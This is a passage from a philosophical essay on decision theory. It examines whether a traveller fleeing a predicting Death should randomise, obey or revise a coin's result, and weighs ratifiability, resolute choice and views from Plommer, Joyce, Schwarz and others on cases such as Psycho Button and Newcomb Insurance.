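She might toss a second coin to decide whether to obey the first. If Death can foresee neither that coin nor what she does after seeing it, the second coin works, but she could then have used it in the first place. If he still foresees where she will end up, she faces the same choice again. Obeying the second coin is worth 1 − g and disobeying it is worth g, where g is her credence that she will obey it. A third coin would lead to the same problem. The series can end at a decision that Death could not foresee, and Zollman accordingly says that the coin stays acceptable if the predictor could see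 into his brain before the toss but not after it. The series can also end if she has no decision left to make, as when a driver takes her in a closed carriage, though this helps only if Death could not foresee the coin either.

Less than perfect foresight weakens the effect without removing it. Suppose Death is right with probability t about whether she will obey, whatever she does. Then r = tf + (1 − t)(1 − f), and her gain from disobeying is

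2r − 1 = (2t − 1)(2f − 1).

For a traveller who is certain she will obey, f = 1 and the gain from disobeying is 2t − 1. Obedience is therefore stable only if the cost of disobeying is at least 2t − 1. A smaller cost only shifts the point at which she is undecided. With perfect prediction and a cost of 0.2, obeying is worth 1 − f and disobeying is worth f − 0.2, which are equal at f = 0.6. At that point she thinks she will probably obey, but if she becomes any more confident of that, she will prefer to disobey.

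### Why the randomised choice can fail before the toss

So far the problem has come from what the traveller learns after the toss. Plommer thinks this is a serious difficulty for Arntzenius and Wallace, but his main argument is that if the predictor can foresee the result, the randomised choice is already a bad one before the traveller learns it.

In his two-box game, the host puts $100 in the box he predicts the contestant will leave closed, and she gets a $10 bonus for opening box A. Her deliberation reaches equilibrium when her credence that she will open A is 11/20. Suppose she is certain that she will use a device that selects A with that probability, and certain that the host has foreseen which box she will open. She is then certain that she will not get the $100. She will get $10 if the device selects A and nothing if it selects B, so the randomised choice is worth 11/20 × $10 = $5.50.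 Yet opening either box outright is worth $55, since A is worth 9/20 × $100 + $10 and B is worth 11/20 × $100.

A random choice between two options worth $55 each can be worth only $5.50, which Plommer explains with a bet about pets. An animal shelter will send a new owner two brothers, Tom and Tim, and has tossed a fair coin to decide whether to send cats or dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. A friend proposes that the owner bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. She is certain to lose under this arrangement, because the brothers belong to the same species. Averaging the values of the two fair bets gives the wrong value for the arrangement, because Tom's species, which selects the bet, is correlated with Tim's, which settles it.

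The contestant's position is similar. Once she is certain that she will use the device, she gives credence to only two situations.

| | Device will select A, $100 is in B | Device will select B, $100 is in A |
|---|---|---|
| Her credence | 11/20 | 9/20 |
| Open A outright | 10 | 110 |
| Open B outright | 100 | 0 |
| Use the device | 10 | 0 |

Opening A outright pays as much as the device in the first situation and $110 more in the second. Opening B outright pays $90 more than the device in the first situation and the same in the second. So she can tell, without knowing the odds, that she would do at least as well by ignoring the device and opening either box.

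Plommer argues that it contradicts the description of the game to treat the device's selection as independent of where the money is, and so to value the randomised choice at the average of the two boxes. If the two were independent, the contestant would have a credence of 11/20 × 9/20 = 99/400 that the device will select A with the $100 inside, and the same credence that it will select B with the $100 inside. She would then be 49.5 per cent confident of beating a host who she is certain has foreseen which box she will open. The average is correct against a choice-foreseeing host, because in that case the selection is independent of where the money is.

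### The general formula

Plommer generalises the argument to any problem with two acts, A and B, neither of which is ratifiable. Let M be the choice to have a device select A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. As before, U_X(Y) is the value of Y to an agent who is certain she will do X. Plommer assumes that an act is equally strong evidence about the state K whether the agent chooses it outright or a device selects it, so P(K | A and M) = P(K | A), and likewise for B.

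An agent certain of M has a credence of p × P(K | A) that she will do A in state K, and a credence of (1 − p) × P(K | B) that she will do B in K. Multiplying each credence by the value of the outcome and adding up gives

U_M(M) = p × U_A(A) + (1 − p) × U_B(B).

Given that the agent makes a randomised choice, the choice is worth the average of what each act is worth given that the agent performs that act. In the two-box game, U_A(A) = 10 and U_B(B) = 0, which gives the $5.50.

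The agent assesses doing A outright differently. She holds fixed her present credence in each state, which is p × P(K | A) + (1 − p) × P(K | B), and asks what A would bring about there. The result is

U_M(A) = p × U_A(A) + (1 − p) × U_B(A).

Subtracting the first formula from the second,

U_M(A) − U_M(M) = (1 − p) × [U_B(A) − U_B(B)].

The bracket is positive because B is not ratifiable, which means that an agent certain of B would rather do A. The agent therefore prefers A to the randomised choice whenever p is less than 1, and by the same reasoning prefers B to it whenever p is greater than 0. So if neither act is ratifiable, no mixture of them is either. *Dicing with death* contains a special case, in which Schwarz values the traveller's indecision at 0 because Death foresees how it will end.

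A causal decision theorist might object to the first formula because it bases M's value on what the agent expects to receive, not on what M would cause. Plommer answers that both methods give the same value for an agent who is certain of M. If she is certain that she will use the device and will not get the $100, she should also be certain that she would not get it if she used the device. This principle is part of one standard logic of conditionals. Plommer also shows that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory yields the same formula without this principle.

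The result is consistent with Halpern's proof that a ratifiable option exists when randomising is free. The proof assumes that the outcome of a randomised choice in each state is the corresponding mixture of the pure outcomes. That assumption fails here because, if the $100 is in A, a contestant who uses the device gets nothing, whereas a mixture at her odds would give her $60.50.

She cannot improve matters by fine-tuning the odds. Suppose the device is a pointer that stops somewhere between 0 and 1, and she opens A if it stops below a threshold. She is certain that she will set the threshold at p, and the host has used this to foresee which box she will open. If she moved the threshold to q instead, she would change the result only if the pointer stopped between p and q, and then she would open the box with the $100. Plommer values this alternative at

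10q + 100 × |p − q|.

With p = 0.55, moving the threshold to 0.6 is worth $11, compared with $5.50 for leaving it where it is. The value keeps rising as she moves the threshold further in either direction, up to $55 at 0 or 1, where she simply opens a box.

### Psycho Button

The same reasoning applies to Egan's case of the button that kills all psychopaths, now usually called Psycho Button. Plommer calls the man Paul and gives him Johnny's values (10 for a world without psychopaths, −100 for dying). Paul thinks he is 95 per cent likely to be a psychopath if he presses the button and 5 per cent likely if he does not. If h is his credence that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth 10 − 110h, which is 0 when h = 1/11. Since h equals 0.05 plus 0.9 times his credence that he will press, his deliberation reaches equilibrium when his credence that he will press is 1/22.

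Arntzenius's method gives pressing with probability 1/22 a value of 0, the average of two acts worth 0 each. Plommer's formula gives it a negative value. Pressing is worth 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5 given that Paul presses, and refraining is worth 0 given that he refrains, so the randomised choice is worth −94.5/22, or about −4.3. If he makes it, he has a 4.3 per cent chance of being a psychopath who presses and dies, which is worth −100, and only a 0.23 per cent chance of being a healthy man who presses and enjoys the result, which is worth 10.

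A version of the case in Schwarz's *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* gives a similar figure. In this version, only a psychopath would press, and Paul's death has a value of −90. Paul's deliberation settles at a 10 per cent inclination to press. Pressing and refraining are each worth 0, but being undecided is worth 0.1 × (−90) = −9 if the way his indecision ends still reveals whether he is a psychopath. That depends on whether psychopathy influences the process that breaks the tie.

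### Can a coin be correlated with the state?

An obvious objection is that Paul could use a real randomising device, such as a 22-sided die, and press only if it shows a 1. His mental health doesn't influence the die, so if he presses because of the die, his pressing is not evidence that he is a psychopath.

Plommer replies that this changes the case. Paul is supposed to think that if he presses, he is 95 per cent likely to be a psychopath. By Bayes's theorem, if his credence in pressing is 1/22, he must think that he will press with probability 0.475 if he is a psychopath and 0.0025 if he is not. If the die decided, both probabilities would be 1/22, or about 0.045. Paul therefore cannot believe both that his act is strong evidence about his mental health and that it depends only on the die. Plommer adds that he is free to stipulate a case in which the correlation survives, and quotes Wallace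 as reading Psycho Button that way.

This answer shows that the case is coherent but narrows what the argument proves. A process that leads psychopaths to press 190 times as often as other people is not much like a die. Plommer's figures fit an agent who supplies the randomness herself, as in the mixed decisions that Arntzenius defends. They do not show that a person who is sure to follow a real die faces the same loss.

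The die may still be no help to Paul for another reason, which Joyce (2009) explains in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* with a different example of Egan's. An assassin has a gun aimed at King Alfred. Killing him would bring a golden age, worth 10. Shooting and missing would lead to torture, worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they would miss. The lesion also gives 70 per cent of the people who have it the nerve to shoot, whereas only 10 per cent of people without it shoot. With a credence of 0.3 in having the lesion, the assassin values shooting at 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4.

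Now suppose he can toss a fair coin to decide, and that neither the decision to toss nor the result is correlated with the lesion. His credence in having the lesion then stays at 0.3 even when he is certain that he will toss. At that credence, tossing is worth 2 and shooting outright is worth 4, so tossing is not ratifiable. The same holds for any other odds, because randomising is always worth between 0 and 4. Shooting outright isn't ratifiable either, because if the assassin is certain that he will shoot, his credence in the lesion is 0.75 and shooting is worth −5.

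Removing the correlation between the device and the state is therefore not enough. If Death foresees the agent's choice, tossing a fair coin is ratifiable because the decision to toss is evidence about where Death is, and that evidence makes the two cities equally good. But the assassin's decision to toss gives him no evidence about the lesion, so shooting looks as attractive as before.

Joyce also observes that people can usually go back on a decision to randomise and defy the device. An act can therefore remain correlated with the state even if the coin is fair. Suppose that 1,000 people toss a coin to decide whether to shoot, and that the lesion affects only whether they have the nerve to obey. Of the 300 with the lesion, 150 get the result "shoot" and 105 go through with it. Of the 700 without it, 350 get that result and only 35 go through with it. So 105 of the 140 people who shoot have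 the lesion, which is 75 per cent, the same proportion as among people who decide without a coin. An assassin who sees "shoot" has learned nothing about whether he has the lesion, and shooting is still worth 4. As he becomes sure that he will obey, its value falls to −5, because obeying is evidence that he has the lesion.

In Joyce's example, Plommer's conclusion also holds without the assumption that each act remains equally strong evidence about the state. Joyce describes an alternative on which the agent holds fixed how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot, and lets how strongly shooting indicates the lesion vary. Deliberation settles on a credence of 0.6 in shooting under Plommer's assumption and 0.4 under the alternative. But if the process that selects the act is correlated with the lesion, randomising with those probabilities of shooting is worth −3 under both Plommer's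 assumption (0.6 × (10 − 20 × 0.75)) and the alternative (0.4 × (10 − 20 × 0.875)), while shooting and holding fire are each worth 0.

The objection about real coins is weaker when a predictor is involved. An ordinary coin obeys the laws of mechanics, so someone who knew enough about the traveller's hand and the surrounding air could foresee how the coin would land. The coin's result and Death's location would then be correlated because both depend on the same earlier facts.

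If the device is truly indeterministic, no earlier fact settles the result. Death could then do better than the odds only by luck or with information from the future, and Plommer excludes backward causation and crystal balls when he sets up Newcomb's problem. So whether Death counts as result-foreseeing depends on the traveller's device as well as on Death's powers. Plommer's claim that Death must be result-foreseeing is hard to maintain if the traveller has an indeterministic device and no further choice once it has operated.

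Information about the future can produce a correlation that isn't due to any prediction. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* describes a woman who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers. Whether one meal was contaminated is no evidence about the other. But if she falls ill and then learns that lunch was safe, she should become more confident that dinner was to blame, because learning of a common effect, her illness, has correlated two independent causes.

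The traveller's coin could become correlated with Death's location in the same way. Suppose Death tossed a coin to choose a city, and an infallible crystal ball shows the traveller that they will meet tomorrow. If she is sure she will follow her own coin, heads now proves that Death is in Aleppo, even though he made no prediction. Stern thinks a causal decision theorist should not act on such correlations, and proposes that she update as if something independent of her choice had caused the foreseen meeting. By that rule r stays at ½ and she has no reason to switch. So r depends on how she updates as well as on what she has learned.

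### News that comes from acting

Plommer accepts Joyce's account of the credences at which deliberation should end, but not his view that an agent with those credences may do anything she likes. If the host foresees the result, a contestant whose credence that she will open A is 11/20 values each box at $55 and the device at $5.50. Under the causal formula, she may open either box but may not use the device.

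However, an agent who just picks an act also learns what she is doing. When Paul's hand starts to move towards the button, he becomes more confident that he will press it. If his credence in pressing rises from 1/22 to only 1/10, his credence that he is a psychopath rises from 1/11 to 0.14, and the value of pressing falls from 0 to −5.4. Plommer doubts that Paul would keep his earlier credences until it is too late to stop, because Paul can see his own hand moving.

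## Whether to carry out the result or revise it

The traveller has more time to change her mind than Paul, who has only a moment to notice his hand moving and stop it. She has seen the coin land heads, but the camel for Aleppo doesn't leave until dawn, so she has all evening to decide to stay in Damascus instead.

Her answer depends on what Death foresees. If he foresees choices, seeing heads leaves her credence that he is in Aleppo at ½. If he foresees coin tosses with 80% accuracy, but not what people do after seeing the result, heads raises that credence to 0.8. If he foresees destinations, he knows where she will end up, however she gets there.

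### Calculating afresh

The simplest answer is that she should recalculate. The toss is over, and staying in Damascus would not undo it, break a promise or disappoint anyone. She still wants to survive. *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2011) gives the general principle that an agent should always evaluate her acts by their causal expected utility, computed from her credences at the time. Against the Death who foresees coins, staying in Damascus is now worth 0.8 and going to Aleppo 0.2. If she goes because she earlier decided to follow the coin, she quadruples her risk of dying for the sake of a decision that no longer affects anything she cares about.

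Randomising was supposed to spare the traveller a choice she would regret, but on this view it only delays the regret until she looks at the coin. Plommer raises this objection against Arntzenius and Wallace, and credits a more detailed version to Wedgwood's *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. The title refers to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Frodo wishes that the evil he faces had not come in his lifetime, and Gandalf answers that people can decide only what to do with the time they are given. Wedgwood takes this "time" to be the state of nature, meaning everything about the agent's situation that she cannot affect. By the evening, this includes both the traveller's decision to toss the coin and how it landed.

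Wedgwood also places a condition on options that raises a problem for recommending randomisation. To set aside cases in which an agent chooses an act but abandons the choice at the last moment, he considers only options that she can be practically certain of carrying out if she chooses them. He suggests that other options may not be genuinely available. By that standard, "toss the coin and go where it points" is not available to a traveller who knows that she will recalculate and turn back. She can choose to toss the coin, but she cannot count on the even chance of survival that people have when they toss it and follow the result.

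His own theory does not always require her to turn back. He holds that an agent should base a choice on the credences she would have on the assumption that she makes it. He supports this by comparing choice with belief. The sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may be true, and even very probable on a person's evidence, but it would be irrational for her to believe it because her belief would make it false. To avoid favouring an act merely because it would be good news, he scores each option in each state by how far its value is above or below a benchmark, which for two options is their average value in that state.

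Suppose that switching makes the outcome 0.1 worse for the traveller. If Death is in the coin's city, following is worth 0 and switching 0.9, so following falls 0.45 short of the average of the two. If he is in the other city, following is worth 1 and switching −0.1, so switching falls 0.55 short. Against the Death who foresees destinations, whichever act she does is certain to be the wrong one, but following scores −0.45 and switching −0.55, so she should go to Aleppo. Against the Death who foresees coins, following scores −0.25 and switching 0.25, so she should stay. The objection to randomising is therefore compatible with a theory on which she should sometimes do what the coin directs.

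Weirich reaches the same two verdicts by a different argument, which begins with a criticism of Harper. Harper's rule compares the ratifiable options by their expected utility just before the agent decides. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich tests the rule on a case from Skyrms called the Nice Demon. An agent gets 1 for doing A if the demon predicted A, 2 for doing B if he predicted B, and nothing if he predicted wrongly. Both acts are ratifiable. If she is nearly sure she will do A as she finishes deliberating, Harper's rule selects A, even though choosing B would have been evidence that she would get 2. Weirich argues that expected utilities at the last moment of deliberation "are out of date when a decision is reached", because they leave out the evidence that the decision itself provides.

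Weirich was writing about the moment of decision, but his criticism is stronger once the coin has landed. The fair coin was ratifiable given the traveller's credences before she knew the result. If she can infer from the result where Death probably is, those credences are out of date too. Weirich also complains that Harper's rule gives no satisfactory advice to an agent who cannot randomise, and a traveller who has used her only coin is in much the same position. If Death foresees her destination, neither city is ratifiable.

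Weirich proposes a rule that still applies there. One option opposes a second if an agent who has settled on the second would think the first better, and no chain of further improvements leads back to the second. The agent discards every opposed option and takes whichever remaining option would leave her best off, given that she chooses it. Against the Death who foresees coins, switching opposes following the coin, since a traveller who has settled on switching has no reason to return to the coin. Against the Death who foresees destinations, each act leads back to the other, so neither opposes the other. The traveller is then doomed either way and should follow the coin to avoid the cost of switching.

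The main problem with recalculating after the toss is that it can defeat the toss's purpose, as it did when the traveller stayed in Damascus to avoid packing. The reviser can reply that the traveller's misfortune comes from having a certain character, and that he cannot change it by leaving for Aleppo tonight, since Death filled in his appointment book weeks ago. Causal decision theorists give the same reply in Newcomb's problem, and it is just as good here.

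In Newcomb's problem, however, the reply comes with a stable recommendation to take the box with the extra ten dollars. Against the Death who foresees destinations, recalculating gives no stable recommendation unless we add a rule like Weirich's or Wedgwood's to the causal formula. A traveller who follows the advice to revise may reconsider the coin's selection without ever finding a better act.

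### Keeping to the plan

Plommer doubts that Paul's credences would stay fixed until it is too late to stop. He thinks the only other way to carry out an unratifiable act is to be "resolute", and he asks why anyone would be. He thinks this is harder to answer for an agent who has simply decided on one box than for an agent who selected a box by a randomised choice, but he leaves the question open for both.

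Edward McClennen, who introduced the term "resolute choice", argued that an agent who treats each choice as a new problem must plan around her own future defections, and may have to give up plans that would have served her better. If she can instead let an adopted plan govern her later choices, those plans become available to her. David Gauthier argued for a more limited policy, on which an agent should continue with a plan while she can expect to do better by continuing than she would have done if she had never adopted it.

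The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle that challenges this kind of view. A billionaire offers someone a large sum if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. She would be paid in the morning, so by the afternoon she would have nothing to gain by drinking. But if she knows that she will reason like this, she can hardly form the intention. Gauthier defended drinking, while Michael Bratman, whose work is on intention and planning, argued that a rational agent would not drink.

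The traveller facing the Death who foresees choices has an easier task than the toxin drinker. The coin helps her only if Death could expect her to follow it, just as the billionaire pays only a person who intends to drink. But she loses nothing by following the coin, because Aleppo and Damascus are each worth ½ after the toss. She can therefore be resolute and still maximise causal expected utility. She only needs a habit of breaking ties in favour of the coin. Causal decision theorists have no grounds to object to resolute choice here, since it only adds a way to choose between options that their formula ranks equally.

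When Death can foresee the coin, resolute choice does not require the traveller to accept a survival chance of 0.2 when she could have 0.8. McClennen's argument supports keeping to plans that were good ones to adopt, and "toss the coin and follow it" was a bad plan because she knew before the toss that Death was likely to be wherever the coin sent her. She could have planned to toss the coin and go to the other city, which gives her a 0.8 chance of survival and remains the best option after she sees the result. A resolute traveller and one who recalculates would then act alike. They differ only if she adopted the worse plan by mistake, and resolute choice was never meant to require keeping to a plan adopted that way.

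A real conflict arises only if Death can foresee what she does after seeing the result. Suppose he predicts her destination correctly nine times in ten, and going against the coin lowers her payoff by 0.1. Before the toss, a traveller who is sure that she will follow the coin can expect 0.1, while one who is sure that she will do the opposite can expect 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so following looks like the better plan by 0.1. But after heads, if she is sure that she will obey, going to Aleppo is worth 0.1 and staying is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Following the coin now means giving up 0.7, by her own estimate, to keep to a plan that was better by 0.1 before the toss.

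Gauthier's test does not settle whether she should carry out the result. She must compare what she can expect from continuing with what she would have had if she had never adopted the plan, and the answer depends on whether she holds Death's location fixed. If she does, adopting the plan made no difference to him, but the plan may look beneficial if she lets his location vary with the sort of traveller she is. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree on the same point, and a causal decision theorist will count only the comparison that holds his location fixed. In Gauthier's typical examples, such as promises and threats, having the plan produces the benefit because other people find out about it and respond, but nothing the traveller does now changes Death's appointment book.

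Philosophers who defend the stability of intentions rely less on the advantages of a plan than on the disadvantages of reconsidering it. Bratman starts from the premise that people have limited time and attention, and could not coordinate with others or with themselves if they reconsidered everything. A person who has decided on a train is usually right not to compare timetables again on the way to the station. Richard Holton applies a similar thought to temptation. Someone who expects to want a cigarette tonight resolves not to smoke so that she can withstand the desire. When the desire arrives, it can be rational for her not to reconsider, because the desire is likely to distort her judgement.

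Holton's description fits the traveller's situation only in part. She could foresee that she would be inclined to defy the coin, and she might have resolved in advance to ignore the inclination. But temptation gives a person reason to trust her earlier judgement over her later one, and the traveller has no such reason. Her tastes have not changed and her mind is clear. She has seen how the coin landed and correctly inferred where Death probably is, so if her two judgements differ, the later one is better informed. The time needed to reconsider does not justify refusing to do so either, because the calculation takes a minute and her life depends on it.

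Bratman has suggested a further test for sticking to a plan under temptation, which is whether the agent would be glad at the end to have stuck to it and would regret having given in. The dieter and the smoker often pass this test. But a traveller who follows the coin when Death foresees the result will, four times in five, arrive in Aleppo and wish she had stayed at home.

Someone might object that the traveller's evidence is not new, because she knew the coin would show heads or tails and her plan already said what to do in each case. This counts against the view that plans lapse whenever information arrives, since a plan may be designed to use information. However, it shows only that she should have taken the meaning of heads into account when she made the plan. If she did, and still planned to go to Aleppo, she needs a reason to go that the evidence does not defeat. For the choice-foreseeing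 Death she has one, because the evidence leaves a tie. For the others, the literature on resolve offers her little, because it was built mainly around shifting desires and responsive partners.

### Anything goes

Joyce uses new numbers for Egan's assassination case to defend his view that an agent may do anything once her deliberation has settled. Killing Alfred is still worth 10 and not shooting 0, but shooting and missing is now worth −30. One person in five has the lesion, and 80 per cent of people with it can bring themselves to shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. At the outset, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so it seems better than not shooting.

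Joyce argues that the assassin should not act on this figure until he has used the information freely available to him, a requirement Joyce calls Full Information. In Joyce's blackjack example, a player has a seven showing and the dealer an eight, and she has not looked at her other card. She can work out that she probably has less than 17 and that taking another card has the higher expected payoff. But if looking is free, she would be daft to take another card without looking first. The assassin also has evidence he has not used. His preference for shooting is evidence that he will shoot, and therefore that he has the lesion. Once he has taken all such evidence into account, his credence in the lesion is 0.25 and both acts are worth 0.

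He can still foresee regret. If each act remains as strong a sign of the lesion as it was at the start, then settling on shooting makes him two-thirds confident that he has it, and the value of shooting falls to about −16.7. If he settles on holding fire, his credence in the lesion drops to 1/19 and the value of shooting rises to about 7.9. At equilibrium his credence that he will shoot is 9/28. Weighted by his credences in the two acts, the two later values of shooting average exactly 0, its present value, so his present indifference already takes the expected regrets into account.

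Joyce uses an example to explain why foreseen regret matters only sometimes. An expert warns a person about to eat a bhut jolokia pepper that she will regret it. The warning should stop her because it changes what she expects from eating the pepper. The assassin, in contrast, learns nothing from the thought that he will regret whatever he does. He is also unsure whether the regret would be warranted, meaning that it would survive his learning all the facts. He thinks it 25 per cent likely that regretting a shot would be warranted and 75 per cent likely that regretting restraint would be. A miss would leave him 30 worse off and a lost opportunity 10 worse off, so the expected loss is 7.5 either way. Joyce concludes that the assassin may shoot, hold fire or toss a coin with any bias.

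That permission depends on his not yet knowing what he will do. Suppose he lets a process in his brain that is correlated with the lesion decide, and then learns that it has selected shooting. His credence that he has the lesion rises to two-thirds. This information is free and bears on what shooting would cause, so by Full Information he must use it, and he may no longer shoot. If he acted on his equilibrium credences instead, he would be like a blackjack player who looked at her hidden card and then played as if she hadn't.

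Learning the result leaves the traveller's credences unchanged against only one of the three Deaths, the one who foresees her choice. Heads is then no evidence about where he is, so the tie remains and Joyce's permission still applies. If Death instead foresees how the coin will land, heads breaks the tie and she must switch. In that case Joyce's theory gives the same advice as the instruction to calculate afresh, because that instruction applies the same theory to later evidence.

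The version in which Death foresees destinations is closest to the case Joyce had in mind when he considered an agent who would reverse her choice if she could. Joyce answers that if she cannot reverse it, she has only her equilibrium credences to act on. If she can, she wavers until she is in equilibrium again, as the traveller does over whether to obey the coin. Joyce would say that the traveller may then either obey the coin or disobey it.

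This answer will strike many people as too permissive, especially when the correlation is extreme. Joyce imagines a critic who asks whether the assassin may shoot even if 99.9 per cent of shooters have the lesion. He replies that shooters almost always miss, but people who hold fire almost always pass up an excellent opportunity. This reply works as long as the assassin does not know whether he will shoot. Once he has learned that he will, the misfortune of people who hold fire is irrelevant to his choice. Joyce's reply therefore defends picking an act from the equilibrium, but not carrying it out once the assassin knows which act he has picked.

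### Ending up somewhere without choosing

Schwarz holds that nobody can rationally choose an unratifiable option. Schwarz also distinguishes performing an act from choosing it, which means forming an intention to perform it. In the version where Death foresees the traveller's destination, a traveller who has seen the coin land heads can rationally choose neither to obey it nor to defy it, so whichever she does, she will have performed an act she never chose.

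In the discussion under Schwarz's post, Gallow asked whether acts that the agent gives some credence in the best equilibrium of her deliberation would still be permissible to perform, though not to choose. Schwarz accepted the distinction, which leaves little of his dispute with Joyce. Joyce says that the traveller may pick either city, while Schwarz says that she may choose neither but does nothing impermissible by ending up in either. An observer could not tell from the traveller's journey which of the two views she follows.

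Plommer argues that ratifiability should not be a condition of rational choice, because a requirement binds an agent only if she can meet it, and she cannot meet this one when no option is ratifiable. Schwarz can answer that she can meet it by choosing nothing. While looking for the best response to unstable problems, Schwarz describes the idea that decision theory should primarily recommend a state of decision or indecision, and only secondarily an act.

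However, an undecided traveller still ends up in whichever city requires no further effort. She stays in Damascus if she is undecided when the camel leaves, and the camel carries her on to Aleppo if she begins to doubt after setting out. A competent Death could foresee this as easily as any choice. By Schwarz's own account of the merchant's coin, her indecision is then no more stable than a choice of either city.

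Schwarz's distinction matters less for the other two Deaths because the traveller then has something she can choose. If Death foresees choices, Aleppo and Damascus are both ratifiable after the toss. If he foresees coins, switching is ratifiable and following is not. Schwarz reaches similar verdicts on a case of Gallow's, in which an agent takes one of three boxes and may then pay to exchange it. If she took her box at random and the predictor could not foresee which one she would get, she should keep it. If he could foresee it, she has to switch if she has learned which box she has, but should keep it if she has not. Schwarz finds this worrying, since she can tell in advance that she would want to switch whichever box she turned out to have.

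The closing advice about unseen boxes also applies to the traveller. While the coin is hidden under a cup, she has no reason to go against its result. A causal decision theorist who knows this may ask somebody else to look at the coin for her.

### Leaving it to someone else

She could make the coin's result irrevocable by hiring the driver with the closed carriage, provided that he ignores any instructions she gives on the way. Joyce uses this kind of arrangement in his example of picking between equally good acts, in which a person tosses a coin and is "irrevocably bound" to do one thing on heads and another on tails. That person cannot disobey the coin, so this example of a harmless use of chance does not show that an agent who is free to disobey has a reason to comply.

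The arrangement must remove her power to intervene as well as her task of carrying out the result. If an assistant buys the camel ticket for her but first tells her that the coin landed heads and waits for her confirmation, she can still refuse. If he has orders to proceed unless he hears from her, she can still defy the coin by sending him a message. She must be unable to cancel the order, or must learn the result too late to cancel it.

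Whether a causal decision theorist would want such a driver depends first on when she can hire him. Suppose Death has not yet filled in his appointment book and will soon learn of her arrangements, but cannot foresee how the coin will land. Hiring the driver will then make Death uncertain where to wait. This raises her chance of survival from about 0 to ½, so she should pay any fee worth less than half her life. This is an ordinary case of causing a good effect, and evidential decision theorists will agree with her.

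Once Death has filled in the book, the driver can affect what the traveller does but not where Death waits. His value to her therefore depends on what she would do without him. Suppose that, against the choice-foreseeing Death, she would have a one in four chance of turning back on a whim and losing 0.1. The driver then saves her an expected 0.025. She might also pay him a little to end a tiresome evening. She would not pay him to improve her odds of survival, because they are ½ in either city.

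She should refuse the driver, even if he works for nothing, when she faces the Death who foresees coins. She survives one time in five with the driver, but four times in five if she stays free to look at the coin and do the opposite. Binding herself makes the randomised choice easier to carry out, but it also prevents her from using what she learns from the result.

In the remaining case, Death can foresee where people will end up if they decide for themselves, but not how the driver's coin will land. This is a version of Ahmed's merchant case with a carriage added. The traveller wants to hire the driver only until she has decided to do so, and the causal decision theorist is no better able than before to explain why she should pay him.

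Being able to bind herself may even leave an agent worse off. Schwarz describes a game in which a predictor has put $100 in an opaque box if and only if he predicted that the agent would take that box alone. She may take the box alone, take both it and an empty transparent box, or toss a coin to decide. Then she bets on whether the predictor correctly predicted how many boxes she took. Suppose she follows the version of causal decision theory that selects the best of the stable options. If she makes the two choices separately, she takes one box, bets that the prediction was correct and gets $125. If she settles both choices at once, her only stable option is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which yields $75 on average.

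If the two agents faced the same box, the one who binds herself would never do worse. With $100 inside, both plans have an expected payoff of $125. With nothing inside, her plan of tossing the coin and betting against the predictor yields $25 on average, while the other plan loses $75. The agent who binds herself does worse because the predictor is less likely to have filled the box of someone with that much control. Schwarz concludes that an agent who can bind her later choice in this game should not do so.

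When someone offers the traveller a driver, she faces a new decision problem, with a new option and perhaps a different prediction. The new problem may be better, but it does not settle whether a traveller who has seen heads and has no driver should leave for Aleppo. Making it impossible for her to stay would not give her a reason to go.

### Which answers differ in practice

The table shows what a traveller who planned to follow the coin would do after seeing heads. It applies if staying in Damascus carries no extra penalty for her. Resolve here means keeping to that plan even if it was a poor one to adopt.

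| | Choice-foreseeing Death | Death who foresees coins | Death who foresees destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate afresh | Either city | Damascus | No stable answer |
| Keep to the plan | Aleppo | Aleppo | Aleppo |
| Joyce | Either city | Damascus | Either city |
| Schwarz | May choose either city | Damascus | May choose neither, ends up in one |
| Driver hired before the toss | Aleppo | Aleppo | Aleppo |

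When Death foresees the traveller's choice, the disagreement is about whether she is required to go to Aleppo or merely permitted to. Her chance of survival is ½ in either city, and even a small penalty for switching would make every traveller go to Aleppo. The difference would matter if Death could also tell which travellers treat a tie as an excuse to stay at home.

When Death can foresee coin tosses, the answers lead to different actions. A traveller who recalculates, or who follows Joyce or Schwarz, stays in Damascus and has a 0.8 chance of living. A traveller who keeps to the plan, or whose driver keeps to it, has a 0.2 chance. The three causal views agree here, and their argument is stronger.

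If Death foresees destinations, a traveller who decides for herself dies in whichever city she reaches. Joyce calls her act permissible, Schwarz says that she did not choose it, and a defender of resolve may praise her for keeping to her plan, but she dies on all three accounts. Only the driver could change the outcome, and only if Death cannot foresee the driver's coin toss.

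## Whether an acceptable plan stays acceptable

A traveller who sees heads and stays in Damascus abandons her original plan, but if Death can foresee how coins land, that plan was bad anyway. It would be more troubling if a plan were permissible under causal decision theory at the start, but one of its acts later became impermissible even though the agent had done nothing since except begin to carry out the plan.

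### What consistency could require

Schwarz looks for such cases among ideally rational agents whose basic desires never change and who learn nothing relevant about the world between choices. He calls a plan choosable if the agent could rationally choose it in an imagined problem where she picks a whole plan at once, and implementable if, at each point of choice, she could rationally choose the act it specifies. Dynamic consistency might then mean any of the following.

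- Implementation: every choosable plan is implementable.
- Continuation: if a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it is still choosable at any later point, once the agent has carried out the earlier part.
- Stepwise support: if a plan has the highest causal expected utility for an agent who is certain that she will follow it, then each act in it has the highest causal expected utility for her when its time comes.

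Continuation concerns the rest of the plan, which she accepts or rejects as a whole. Implementation and stepwise support concern only the next act, so they also depend on what she would do later if she departed from the plan now.

### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed's game Newcomb Insurance tests these principles. In Schwarz's version with a coin, an agent who can settle both of her choices at once does worse than one who cannot. She can take an opaque box alone, take it together with an empty box, or toss a fair coin to decide between the two. The opaque box holds $100 if and only if the predictor expected her to take it alone. The predictor can foresee a toss but not how the coin will land. Before she sees what is inside, she must also bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

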